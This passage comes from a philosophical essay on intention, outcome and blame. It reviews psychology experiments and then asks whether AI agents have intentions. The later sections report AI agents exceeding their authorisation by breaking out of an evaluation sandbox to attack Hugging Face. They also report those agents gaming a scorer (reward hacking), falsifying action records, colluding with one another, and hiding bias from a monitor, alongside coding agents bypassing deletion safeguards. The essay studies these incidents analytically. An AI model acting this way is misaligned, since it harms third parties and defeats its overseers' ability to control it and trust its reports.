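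Existence uncertainty also exposes a flaw in the formula, because following it can lead us to blame a company even when there is a 70% chance that it has no mind. We set the loss from wrongly blaming an innocent agent at 9, mainly because of the harm to that agent. If the company has no mind, blame can't hurt its feelings, so we might set the loss in that case at zero. The expected loss from blaming the company would then come only from the 1.5% chance that it has intentions and is innocent, which gives 0.015 × 9 = 0.135. The expected loss from holding back would be higher, at 0.285 × 1 = 0.285, so the formula would favor blame. This absurd result supports the view that blame must be deserved as well as have a low expected loss. Blaming something without a mind may also do harm if it distracts attention from the people who could have prevented what happened.

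Vilhauer considers whether his standard of reasonable doubt would require us to act on doubts that other people have minds. He replies that morality seems to take other minds for granted, since relations with other people are essential to it. He had already argued in *Taking Free Will Skepticism Seriously* (2012) that doubt about free will differs from doubt about other minds because it is compatible with basic moral reasons. His reply deals with a general doubt about everyone's mind, but not with a particular doubt about a company or a wasp, which we can have while taking one another's minds for granted.

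Adam Smith thought that resentment is fully appropriate only towards something that caused the pain on purpose and can feel pain itself. He noticed that we get angry for a moment with a stone that hurts us, until we remember that it can't feel anything. A dog or an ox is a better target than a stone because it can suffer, but it can't understand that it is suffering because of what it did. Smith thought the main aim of resentment is to make the offender understand this and repent.

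Judging by the result avoids these questions as long as it is used only to decide who pays. Until 1846, under English law, an object or animal that had caused a person's death had to be forfeited to the Crown as a "deodand". An owner could lose a cart this way without anyone supposing that the cart had meant to kill. Deterrence works only on something that can respond to a penalty, but that thing need not be capable of deserving one. For example, a dog may learn to leave sheep alone without being to blame for chasing them.

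An objective standard is harder to apply here, because even negligence assumes an agent that could have noticed the danger. For a company, a court can look at the practices of other companies and ask whether a well-run warehouse would let a weekend job delete safety records. For a dog, it usually makes more sense to ask whether the owner should have repaired the fence.

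## How people weigh intention and outcome in judging humans and machines

Michael Moore's main evidence that luck changes blame is that people resent those who succeed in harming them more than those who try and fail. Psychologists measure such reactions by giving people short stories that differ in one or two details and asking them to judge the person in the story. The results depend heavily on which moral question they ask.

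### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, wrote a story about Jenny, who is welding a piece of metal while her partner holds it. The story varies whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will travel down the metal or thinks it won't, and whether the hand is burned or avoids being burned because the partner happens to let go. These three details produce eight versions, and Cushman wrote the same eight for seven other settings. Separate groups of 160 people rated the behaviour online, each group using one seven-point scale. The table shows how much of the variation in the average ratings each detail explained.

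| Question | What Jenny believed | What she wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The outcome hardly affected judgments of wrongness, but it explained about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. Belief mattered more than desire for every question. Cushman finds this intuitive, since someone who serves a guest a cake she believes is poisonous does wrong even if she doesn't want to hurt him, while someone who merely hopes the cake is poisonous, without believing it, does not. The exact percentages depend on the stories, and the outcome might well have counted for more if Jenny's welding had killed her partner.

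In a further experiment, Jenny's partner lets go in time but then picks up another piece of hot metal and is burned by it. When Jenny had tried to burn her partner, people blamed her less in this version than when nobody got hurt. Her intention is the same in both versions and she causes no harm in either, so neither an intention-based nor an outcome-based account would predict the difference. Cushman suggests that people reach moral judgments in two ways. One starts from a harm and looks for whoever caused it, and the other starts from an act and examines the state of mind behind it. On this account, when the other piece of metal burns the partner, people look for the cause and find that it wasn't Jenny, so they blame her less. When nobody is burned, there is no harm to explain, so they judge her only by her state of mind.

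### Two mothers and a bath

The stories about Jenny state what she believed and wanted. But many accidents result from carelessness, and then people have to judge how careless the agent was. In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery tested whether a bad outcome changes that judgment. In their scenario, Anna and Beth are each running a bath for a two-year-old son when the phone rings. Each tells her son to stay where he is and leaves the room for five minutes. Beth's son obeys, but Anna's has drowned when she returns.

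One group of 196 people read about only one mother, and another group of 95 read about both. The table gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings spread. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Judgment | Effect of the drowning, one mother | Effect, both mothers | People who rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
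| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Impermissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

The effects on impermissibility were small enough to be due to chance. When Kneer and Machery asked another 89 people directly whether Anna was as blameworthy as Beth, 87% agreed, but only 52% agreed that she deserved as much punishment.

To find out why people judge Anna more harshly when they read about her alone, Kneer and Machery ran a larger study with 566 people, who each read about one mother. On seven-point scales, participants rated the wrongness of Anna's behaviour at 6.00 and Beth's at 5.17, and the punishment deserved at 4.60 for Anna and 3.15 for Beth. They thought the two mothers had known and believed much the same things. But they put the probability of an accident at 59% for Anna and 47% for Beth, and agreed more strongly that Anna *should* have realised it was high.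 This looks like hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable once we know it happened.

Kneer and Machery calculated that the difference in perceived negligence accounts for part of the drowning's effect on judgments of both wrongness and punishment. They say the rest might be a direct effect of the outcome, because they could have missed some other intermediate factor. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on when intentions matter to moral judgment, presents the direct effect as established. The calculation also has a weakness, because people gave their verdict before they answered the questions about negligence. Some may have rated Anna as more negligent to justify having condemned her.

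Later studies found a similar pattern with other stories. Kneer and Skoczen (2022), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. When the outcome was harmful, people again thought in retrospect that the harm had been more probable, and so judged the agent more negligent and more culpable. Nobes and Panagiotaki asked 241 people about someone who confronts a suspected intruder. Perceived negligence had a large effect on every judgment, and harm to the suspect also had a strong direct effect on punishment. In *They should have known better*, 341 people judged a driver, and most wanted severe punishment only if she had both been negligent and caused harm. Across these studies, the evidence that outcomes directly affect judgments is good for punishment and much weaker for wrongness and blame.

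Cushman found that people judge blame the way they judge punishment, whereas Kneer and Machery found that they judge it the way they judge wrongness. The wording of the questions may explain some of the difference. Cushman asked how much blame Jenny deserved, so people could blame her for the burn. Kneer and Machery asked how blameworthy Anna was "for leaving her son alone", which Beth also did, so their question was about the shared act rather than its outcome.

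### Calling a side effect intentional

A bad outcome can also change what people say about the agent's intention. In Joshua Knobe's best-known experiment, published in 2003, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and will also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. A second version is identical except that the programme *helps* the environment. Knobe questioned 78 people in a Manhattan park. Of those who read the first version, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read the second said he had helped it intentionally.

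In both versions the chairman foresees the effect but doesn't aim at it, yet people tend to call only the harmful effect intentional. This difference is known as the side-effect effect. Cushman says people seem to treat belief as enough to make a blameworthy act intentional, but not a praiseworthy one. They may still think the chairman wasn't *trying* to pollute, just as the man who pumped poisoned water for his wages wasn't trying to kill.

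Disapproval of a person can have a similar influence. Kupfer and colleagues describe a study by Mark Alicke in which a speeding driver causes an accident. People judged his state of mind more harshly, for instance calling him more reckless, if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. Jurors who disapprove of what Ruth did may likewise be too quick to conclude that she meant to keep the reports from the inspector, even if the evidence shows only that she expected that to happen.

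### Judging accidents in other societies

Researchers recruited Americans for most of these experiments. In 2016, H. Clark Barrett and colleagues compared 322 people in ten places: Los Angeles, a rural part of Ukraine, and eight small-scale societies that live by hunting, herding or small farming. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people in Los Angeles and Ukraine paid more attention to states of mind than people in the other eight did. But in every society, the weight people gave to intention depended on the situation.

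Anthropologists have long reported that people in some Pacific societies believe nobody can truly know another person's thoughts, an idea known as the opacity of mind. According to accounts of how these societies settle disputes, people attend more to actions and consequences than to intentions. Rita McNamara and colleagues tested this in 2019 on Yasawa, a Fijian island where people normally avoid speculating about one another's minds. The islanders judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts, while North Americans put less emphasis on the outcome. After an exercise that made them think about thoughts, the islanders instead judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents. They could evidently consider intentions but did not usually give them priority.

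Kupfer and colleagues explain such differences by arguing that working out what someone intended takes effort and can go wrong, so people do it when the answer is useful, for example in deciding whether to keep a partner. They rely more on outcomes when they can't choose their partners or when they face serious danger. Distraction has a similar effect. People doing another task at the same time still recognise that a harm was accidental but judge it more harshly. The theory fits many findings, though partly because researchers can make it fit almost any pattern if they are free to decide afterwards how difficult, risky or useful it was to work out the intention.

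### Are machines judged by their outcomes?

César Hidalgo and colleagues concluded from more than 80 experiments, described in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo repeated a smaller version with 625 people in Britain for *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022). Each participant read nine stories about Alice, who was a human for 118 participants and a machine for the other 507. In three of the stories, Alice digs through an unmarked grave with an excavator, gives female employees lower pay rises, and injures a pedestrian while swerving to avoid a falling tree. Participants rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional each action was.

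Zhang and colleagues then looked for the formula that best predicted the ratings of wrongness from the other two, with every rating converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

- Human: wrongness = 0.161 + 0.204 × harm + 0.372 × intention + 0.226 × harm × intention
- Machine: wrongness = 0.199 + 0.334 × harm + 0.216 × intention + 0.158 × harm × intention

Putting 0 or 1 into each formula gives its predictions for the four combinations of intention and outcome.

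| Case | Harm | Intention | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe accident | 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Failed attempt | 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Intended harm | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Harmless act | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

People judge a machine more harshly than a human for a severe accident. The formula predicts that they judge a human more harshly than a machine for a failed attempt, but this is less certain because none of the nine stories describes someone who clearly tries to cause harm and fails.

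There are other reasons for caution. Cushman varied harm and intention within a story, but Zhang and colleagues relied on people's own ratings of them, and Knobe's chairman case shows that people who disapprove of an act are more likely to call it intentional. The formula also explains about half of the variation in judgments of the human but only about a quarter for the machine, which means that much of what people dislike in a machine's actions must be something the formula leaves out. The main difference also shrinks when the analysis allows for some people giving higher ratings than others throughout. In an unintended act, harm then adds 0.256 to the wrongness of the machine's action and 0.177 to the human's. The gap of 0.079 has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so it could be due to chance.

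Zhang and colleagues also varied how much *agency* (the ability to plan and act) and *experience* (the ability to feel) they attributed to the machine. Experience had no consistent effect. Greater agency brought people's judgments of the machine closer to their judgments of a human. The predicted wrongness of a severe accident was 0.58 for a machine with low agency, 0.41 for one with high agency and 0.37 for a human.

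Zhang and colleagues have only weak evidence for their claim that agency also makes intention matter more. They analysed the ratings in two ways and left out any term that was not statistically reliable in both. One of the omitted terms reduces the weight of intention as agency rises. If we restore it, at the typical level of harm, agency makes almost no difference to the weight of intention in one analysis and lowers it in the other. The finding that agency makes harm matter less in accidents holds in both analyses.

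### Less blame for the robot when people fall ill

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) varied both the agent's knowledge and the outcome. In their scenario, Jarvis manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Either a dry season leaves the water badly polluted and many people fall ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody falls ill. Each of the 513 participants read one of the twelve versions, about 43 per version.

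The agent's knowledge had by far the largest effect, accounting for 19% of the variation in wrongness and 22% of the variation in blame after setting aside what the other factors explained. People found the act about equally wrong whether a human, a company or a robot did it, and they attributed similar knowledge, and similarly little desire to pollute, to all three. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might say a robot "knows" something only as a figure of speech, so they offered alternatives, including "knew" in quotation marks and "had information". People did not prefer these for the robot.

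When people fell ill, however, the robot received less blame than the employee or the company. It also received less blame than a robot whose fertiliser had harmed nobody. Stuart and Kneer call this second difference the inverse outcome effect. The evidence for this surprising result is weak. If the outcome made no difference to how much people blame the robot, a gap this large would appear by chance about 5% of the time when the robot knew about the pollution, and about 8% of the time when it didn't.

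Stuart and Kneer's preferred explanation is that people want to avoid a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to warrant blame but nobody seems to deserve it. On this account, observers look past the robot for a human who is really responsible when people fall ill, and have less reason to do so when nobody does. Another possibility is that people use blame to teach. They may blame a robot that happened to cause no harm so that it will be more careful, but blame its owners once somebody has suffered.

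Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), a follow-up study of 347 people, did not find the effect. In this study the robot knew of a 20% risk of pollution, and people blamed it about equally whether or not anyone fell ill. The robot's abilities did affect blame. One version had no concept of pollution or human health and could not reason about other minds. People thought it much less reckless than the more sophisticated versions and blamed it less, though they thought its action just as wrong. Kneer and Stuart add that people move blame from the company to the robot as the robot becomes more sophisticated, but the drop in the company's blame was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

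*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports that people in the United States, Japan and Germany judged an action about equally wrong whether a human or a robot pilot performed it, but held the robot less responsible than the human. The difference in responsibility was 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. The robot's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale.

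### How far the two sets of results conflict

When people fell ill, the robot received less blame in one experiment and about the same in the other. If people judged machines mainly by outcomes, it should have received more. The potato-field experiments therefore don't support Hidalgo's conclusion as a claim about blame. But that conclusion rests largely on ratings of wrongness, and people can think an action very wrong without blaming the machine for it.

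The studies also disagree about wrongness, since Stuart and Kneer found that knowledge mattered far more than the outcome for all three agents. One possible reason is that Stuart and Kneer state whether Jarvis knew of the pollution, whereas Zhang and colleagues often leave Alice's state of mind unclear. People who don't know what a machine foresaw may rely on the harm because they have little other information. If so, they might judge machines and humans similarly when given the same information about both. Researchers could test this by stating what Alice knew in some versions of several of her stories, varying the harm, and asking about both wrongness and blame.

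*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments showing that wording also affects these judgments. When the stories described a robot in terms of mental states, people held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, but did not think the bad ones more intentional. They rated a human higher on both responsibility and intention when the consequences were bad, much as with Knobe's chairman. After the researchers removed the mental language and clarified the question about responsibility, people instead gave both robots and humans higher ratings for intention and praise when the consequences were good. Perhaps people assume the best of an agent when nothing in the story suggests a guilty mind. But the question also changed, so removing the mental language may not fully explain the reversal.

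### Sharing blame between a person and an AI system

Most of these experiments involve only one agent to judge. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described a user and an AI system who together cause a theft from bank accounts. In the first of their five studies, the user asks the system to make money, and the system decides by itself to hack the accounts. Fifty people rated blame on a scale from 0 to 100, giving the system 78 and the user 45. They rated the system's causal contribution to the loss at 80 and the user's at 42.

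A second study varied how much the system decided. When the user ordered it to hack the accounts, participants rated the user's blame at 87 and the system's at 47. When the system chose the method, the ratings were 50 and 74. The ratings barely changed when the system also chose the goal, so blame seems to have depended on who decided to do something illegal. Carro and Lagnado recruited 159 people but reported group sizes that add up to 162. The differences in blame are too large for this discrepancy to matter.

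In a third study, with 160 participants, the human and the AI system swapped roles. The table compares the blame each received for the same part in the theft.

| Part in the theft | Human | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to hack the accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks them on the other's orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asks the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Decides to hack them and does so | 94 | 74 |

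The human received at least 20 points more blame than the system in every role. Following orders instead of deciding alone greatly reduced the system's blame but hardly reduced the human's. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse and a system as having much less choice.

Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests reduced the user's blame but left the system's much the same. The user's blame also fell, from 50 to 28, when the story described the system as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, even though the user had done nothing different. A company could make its customers look less guilty just by describing its product in more detail. All five studies concern the same kind of theft, and all the participants were in Britain or the United States, so people may divide blame differently for other harms or in other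 countries.

### Does explaining the effect of outcomes discredit it?

Kneer and Machery draw a philosophical conclusion from Anna and Beth. Nagel's puzzle arises only if people think that the unlucky agent deserves more blame, and most people who compare the two mothers do not think so. The people who read about one mother did judge Anna more harshly, but perhaps they shouldn't have:

1. People judge Anna more harshly largely because they think she was more negligent.
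2. They think so because, once they know about the drowning, they overestimate how likely it was.
3. Negligence depends on the danger that someone could have recognised beforehand, which was the same for both mothers.
4. So the harsher judgment of Anna rests on a mistake, and is no evidence that outcomes themselves affect blame.

This is a debunking argument, meant to discredit a belief by explaining how people come to hold it. Even if it succeeds, it removes only one reason for thinking that outcomes matter. It weakens Moore's position most, because he relies on people's reactions, but it does not affect Honoré's comparison of acting to placing a bet.

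The second step is open to question, because the drowning is evidence about the danger. Suppose half of all two-year-olds would have a 1% chance of drowning in those five minutes, and the other half, who like to climb, would have a 9% chance. Before anyone knows what happened, the best estimate of a child's risk is 5%. If he drowns, he was probably a climber, and the estimate rises to 8.2%. If he doesn't, it falls to 4.8%. So people can reasonably think that Anna's son was in more danger than Beth's. Brian Hedden defends this sort of reasoning in *Hindsight bias is not a bias* (2019).

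Kneer and Machery reply that even if the inference is rational, it doesn't make Anna more negligent, because negligence depends on how likely the accident was when she acted. That seems right if nobody could have known that her son was a climber. But a mother usually does know whether her son is a climber, so the drowning is some evidence that Anna ignored a danger she knew about. Readers can't tell from the story which case applies. If they knew that the boys were equally likely to climb in and that their mothers knew them equally well, they would learn nothing more about Anna's negligence from the drowning, just as we learn nothing more about a driver from a crash once we know that he skipped the brake check.

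A defender of moral luck can also question people's judgments when they compare the mothers. Reading two nearly identical stories together may help people notice what matters, or it may encourage them to give the same answer twice. The question was about leaving a child alone, so people who think Anna deserves more blame *for the death* could still have given both mothers the same rating. The punishment results are stronger evidence for moral luck, since 36% of people still gave Anna and Beth different punishments after reading both stories. But someone who thinks the mothers are equally blameworthy can accept this, because there may be practical reasons to punish more heavily when somebody dies.

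If people call the chairman's pollution intentional because they disapprove of it, their judgments of intention are no more reliable than their judgments of risk. If this is a mistake, it is a reason to measure fault more carefully rather than to reject intention-based accounts. The same is true when people overestimate Anna's negligence, since they are still trying to judge her by her fault. But their harsher judgment of her is evidence for moral luck only if they are responding to the death itself, and the experiments suggest that for blame they mostly are not.

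Courts can try to reduce the mistake. *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* reports tests of three methods, some of them promising, and recommends that criminal lawyers consider them. The warehouse company could similarly ask someone who doesn't know whether the backup worked to judge how careless Ruth was.

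## What can be shown about the intentions of current AI systems

The people who judged Jarvis, the potato-farming robot, could read in the story whether it knew about the pollution. Anyone judging a real AI system has to find out what the system knew. The system is usually a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce text piece by piece. Developers turn a language model into an agent by letting it use tools, for instance to run commands on a computer. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent intends anything when it, for example, deletes a folder of accident reports.

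### Four views of what a language model intends

Some writers say that current AI systems have no intentions. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that a language model produces text without any intention to communicate, though readers tend to assume one. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, reaches a similar conclusion from the way engineers build these systems. Before a system can learn, someone must choose its objective, the quantity that training will make it increase or reduce. Other people choose the training data, the setting and the prompt. Hilbert calls what the objective encodes a goal and reserves "intention" for the human act of choosing it, so on this view any intention the output carries out is a human one.

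If Hilbert is right, nothing a current system does could be evidence of an intention of its own. He would reconsider only if a machine could rewrite all its objectives independently of what people had wanted. This seems too strict. Hilbert compares training to bringing up a child, but children who get their language and values from their parents still form intentions of their own. Training can also produce an aim that nobody chose. For example, developers rewarded a video-game agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the end of the level instead.

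*What Does ChatGPT Want?* (Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, 2025) takes an interpretationist approach, on which a system has whatever beliefs and desires the best interpretation of its behaviour gives it. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, and the evidence for an interpretation is likewise successful prediction, for instance of what an agent will do when somebody changes its task.

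Such interpretations persuade people easily. Users of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's simple 1960s chatbot, credited it with understanding and empathy. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) discuss Cappelen and Dever's reply that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but survives with a modern language model. Freire and colleagues answer that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that a more convincing performance may strengthen the illusion. They use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence, because the term doesn't presuppose human-like intentions. Their warning is a good reason to distrust impressions formed in conversation, but it is a weaker objection to predictions that an observer has tested in new situations.

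Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot plays a character, and that the beliefs and intentions belong to the character. They describe a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot claims to have thought of an object. When the player gives up, the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. But if the player has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well, so it had never settled on one. Aims that changed whenever the prompt suggested a new character would support this view, and an aim that persisted through every change would count against it. Even if the view is right, a language model with the right tools can carry out a character's harmful intentions in the real world.

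Functionalists hold that an intention is any internal state that arises from what the system takes to be true and worth having, keeps the system working on the means, and leads it to act. Behaviour alone can't establish that a system has such a state, because Block's conversation machine could produce the same behaviour by looking up its replies in a table. Researchers would get the best evidence by finding a state inside the program that seems to represent hiding the reports, altering only that state, and checking whether the agent's planning changed to match.

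People who hold these four views can agree about every word an agent writes and every command it runs. But anyone who thinks a language model could have an intention needs evidence that distinguishes pursuing an aim from only appearing to.

### Reflexes, roles and borrowed beliefs

Researchers have run into this problem while studying deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some result. Several groups are trying to build detectors for it. To test a detector, they need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has suitable ones.

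A trained or instinctive response can look like a strategy. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on what she expects her opponent to think. Researchers have trained a language model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. The model's behavior resembles the dog's whining more than the poker player's bluff.

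Other cases are harder to classify. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model came to describe the other applicants more critically, which got the bias past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal the bias, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities without representing the monitor. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a habit, but say only further investigation could tell. Researchers could change what the model has reason to believe about the monitor and see whether the summaries change, much as an owner could test the dog by looking sceptical.

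Role-play also makes a model's intentions hard to identify. Chatbots usually present themselves as honest assistants, so researchers who want examples of deception often put them in a fictional scenario that encourages it. Suppose a prompt tells a model that it is a salesman whose car has a hidden fault, and the model assures a customer that the car is sound. Researchers cannot tell from the transcript whether the model is trying to mislead someone or just playing the part the prompt gave it.

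Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. Suppose a model says that a bridge opened in 1932, but in another conversation it reads a document that gives 1930 and then says 1930. A researcher who takes 1932 to be the model's real belief will label the second answer a lie, although the model may have trusted the document. Some researchers try to avoid questions of intent by looking only for statements the model believes to be false, but they still have to establish what it believes. Smith and colleagues add that questions about a current model's beliefs and goals are difficult to answer at best, and at worst may have no determinate answer.

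### Scheming and the chimpanzees

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, makes a broader criticism of research on AI scheming, which is the covert pursuit by an AI system of goals that its developers or users don't share. It argues that researchers credit AI systems with human traits too readily, rely on anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what scheming would be. The paper sees similar errors in attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers at the time celebrated striking combinations of signs, such as "water bird", which the chimpanzee Washoe made on seeing a swan. But when Herbert Terrace reviewed film of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of the signs had followed prompts from a teacher.

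Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, accept that experiments on scheming have weaknesses like these. Some scenarios encourage the bad behaviour they are supposed to detect, few experiments test a hypothesis, and many show what a model can do when prompted rather than what it tends to do. They therefore looked outside the laboratory, analysing more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on the social network X, and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Some involved coding agents that got round safeguards against deleting files and destroyed important ones, much like the warehouse's software agent. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest doesn't seem to explain the increase.

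The collection shows that such behaviour also happens where no experimenter has set out to produce it, but it is much weaker evidence of scheming. An incident could count as "scheming-related" if it was covert or misaligned without being both, so 698 is not a count of schemes. Users choose what to post and can doctor screenshots. If more people were using agents by March, there would be more incidents even if each agent behaved no worse. Hundreds of anecdotes together can show that a behaviour is common, but to find out what any one system was aiming at, researchers need a record of what came before each act, as Terrace had.

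### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Investigators had something close to such a record after an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. The test gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

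METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. Both METR and OpenAI say that the agents believed and wanted things. A philosopher from any of the four schools could accept this wording, though Hilbert would treat it as shorthand.

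In July, before either investigation was complete, Fortune (2026) reported that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. METR's evidence contradicts this for many of them. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access, but such objections rarely changed what the agents did, and none of the agents tried to alert a human.

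In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". It calls this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developers didn't intend. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

Many of the agents were working on tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and inferred that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. The flag therefore seemed useless to them without either a genuine solution, which many thought impossible, or a way to make the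 flag look honestly earned. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and an agent could have passed by submitting only the flag.

METR also had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and tag each agent's apparent reason or reasons for joining.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
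| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the system had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and either solutions or other agents' records for about 30.

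METR was far from sure of these figures. Its investigators had no time to check the tags carefully, and they thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's record in order to learn about the scorer. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for the analysis and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. A modest bias could change the ranking. If 45 agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and 45 mainly wanted solutions, but the model put 15 of the solution-seekers in the wrong group, it would report 60 and 30, as it did. The finding that nearly all the agents took some interest in the scorer is more reliable, because it would hold even if many of the tags were wrong. But all 100 agents joined when the attack was already under way, and those that began it may have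 had other reasons.

### A means to a higher score

Hilbert describes the intrusion as an attempt to score higher in the evaluation, which is consistent with METR's account. An agent that wants to pass a task it can't solve has a reason to find out how to fool the scorer, so learning about the scorer is a means to passing. Ward and colleagues' test would probably count both the learning and the passing as intended, because most of the agents would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face if they had been guaranteed a pass or shown how the scorer worked. This is hard to check on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI has blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

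METR and OpenAI disagree on the narrower question of whether the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked or to find ready-made solutions. Both are ways to pass, and an agent could try both at once. Since 97 of the 100 agents had one tag and 89 had the other, at least 86 had both.

However, "an attempt to score higher" describes the agents as a group better than it describes every member. In the wider project that the attack grew out of, some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but might help the others. METR quotes one that still had plenty of computing time left: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." That agent wasn't trying to raise its own score. It may have wanted the others to pass, or it may have been repeating what it had learned to do when other agents ask for help, since OpenAI trains its models to work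 together. Another agent called off a similar experiment because the experiment might have kept it from passing.

Whatever the agents' main aim was, breaking into Hugging Face was a means to it, but damaging the company was not. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR describes one agent that found it could shut down some of the company's machines and decided not to. If the agents had intentions, they intended the unauthorised access, just as Bob intended to burn his garage, and the harm to the company was at most a side effect they foresaw.

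### What the agents wrote to themselves

Much of the evidence about motive comes from the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning they wrote before they acted. There are good reasons to take this evidence seriously. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, but they seemed uninterested in falsifying their reasoning, so the investigators could read their plans. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, which puts less pressure on them to write what a reader would like to see. Smith and colleagues also consider the chain of thought a sound basis for labeling deception in 2025 models, though they doubt that it will always be enough.

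But something can influence a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. In its reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. When they left out a hint, the models resembled the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings without mentioning position. These rates may be higher or lower in newer models. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that if agents' written reasoning stopped being reliable, observers could still study what the agents do in the world.

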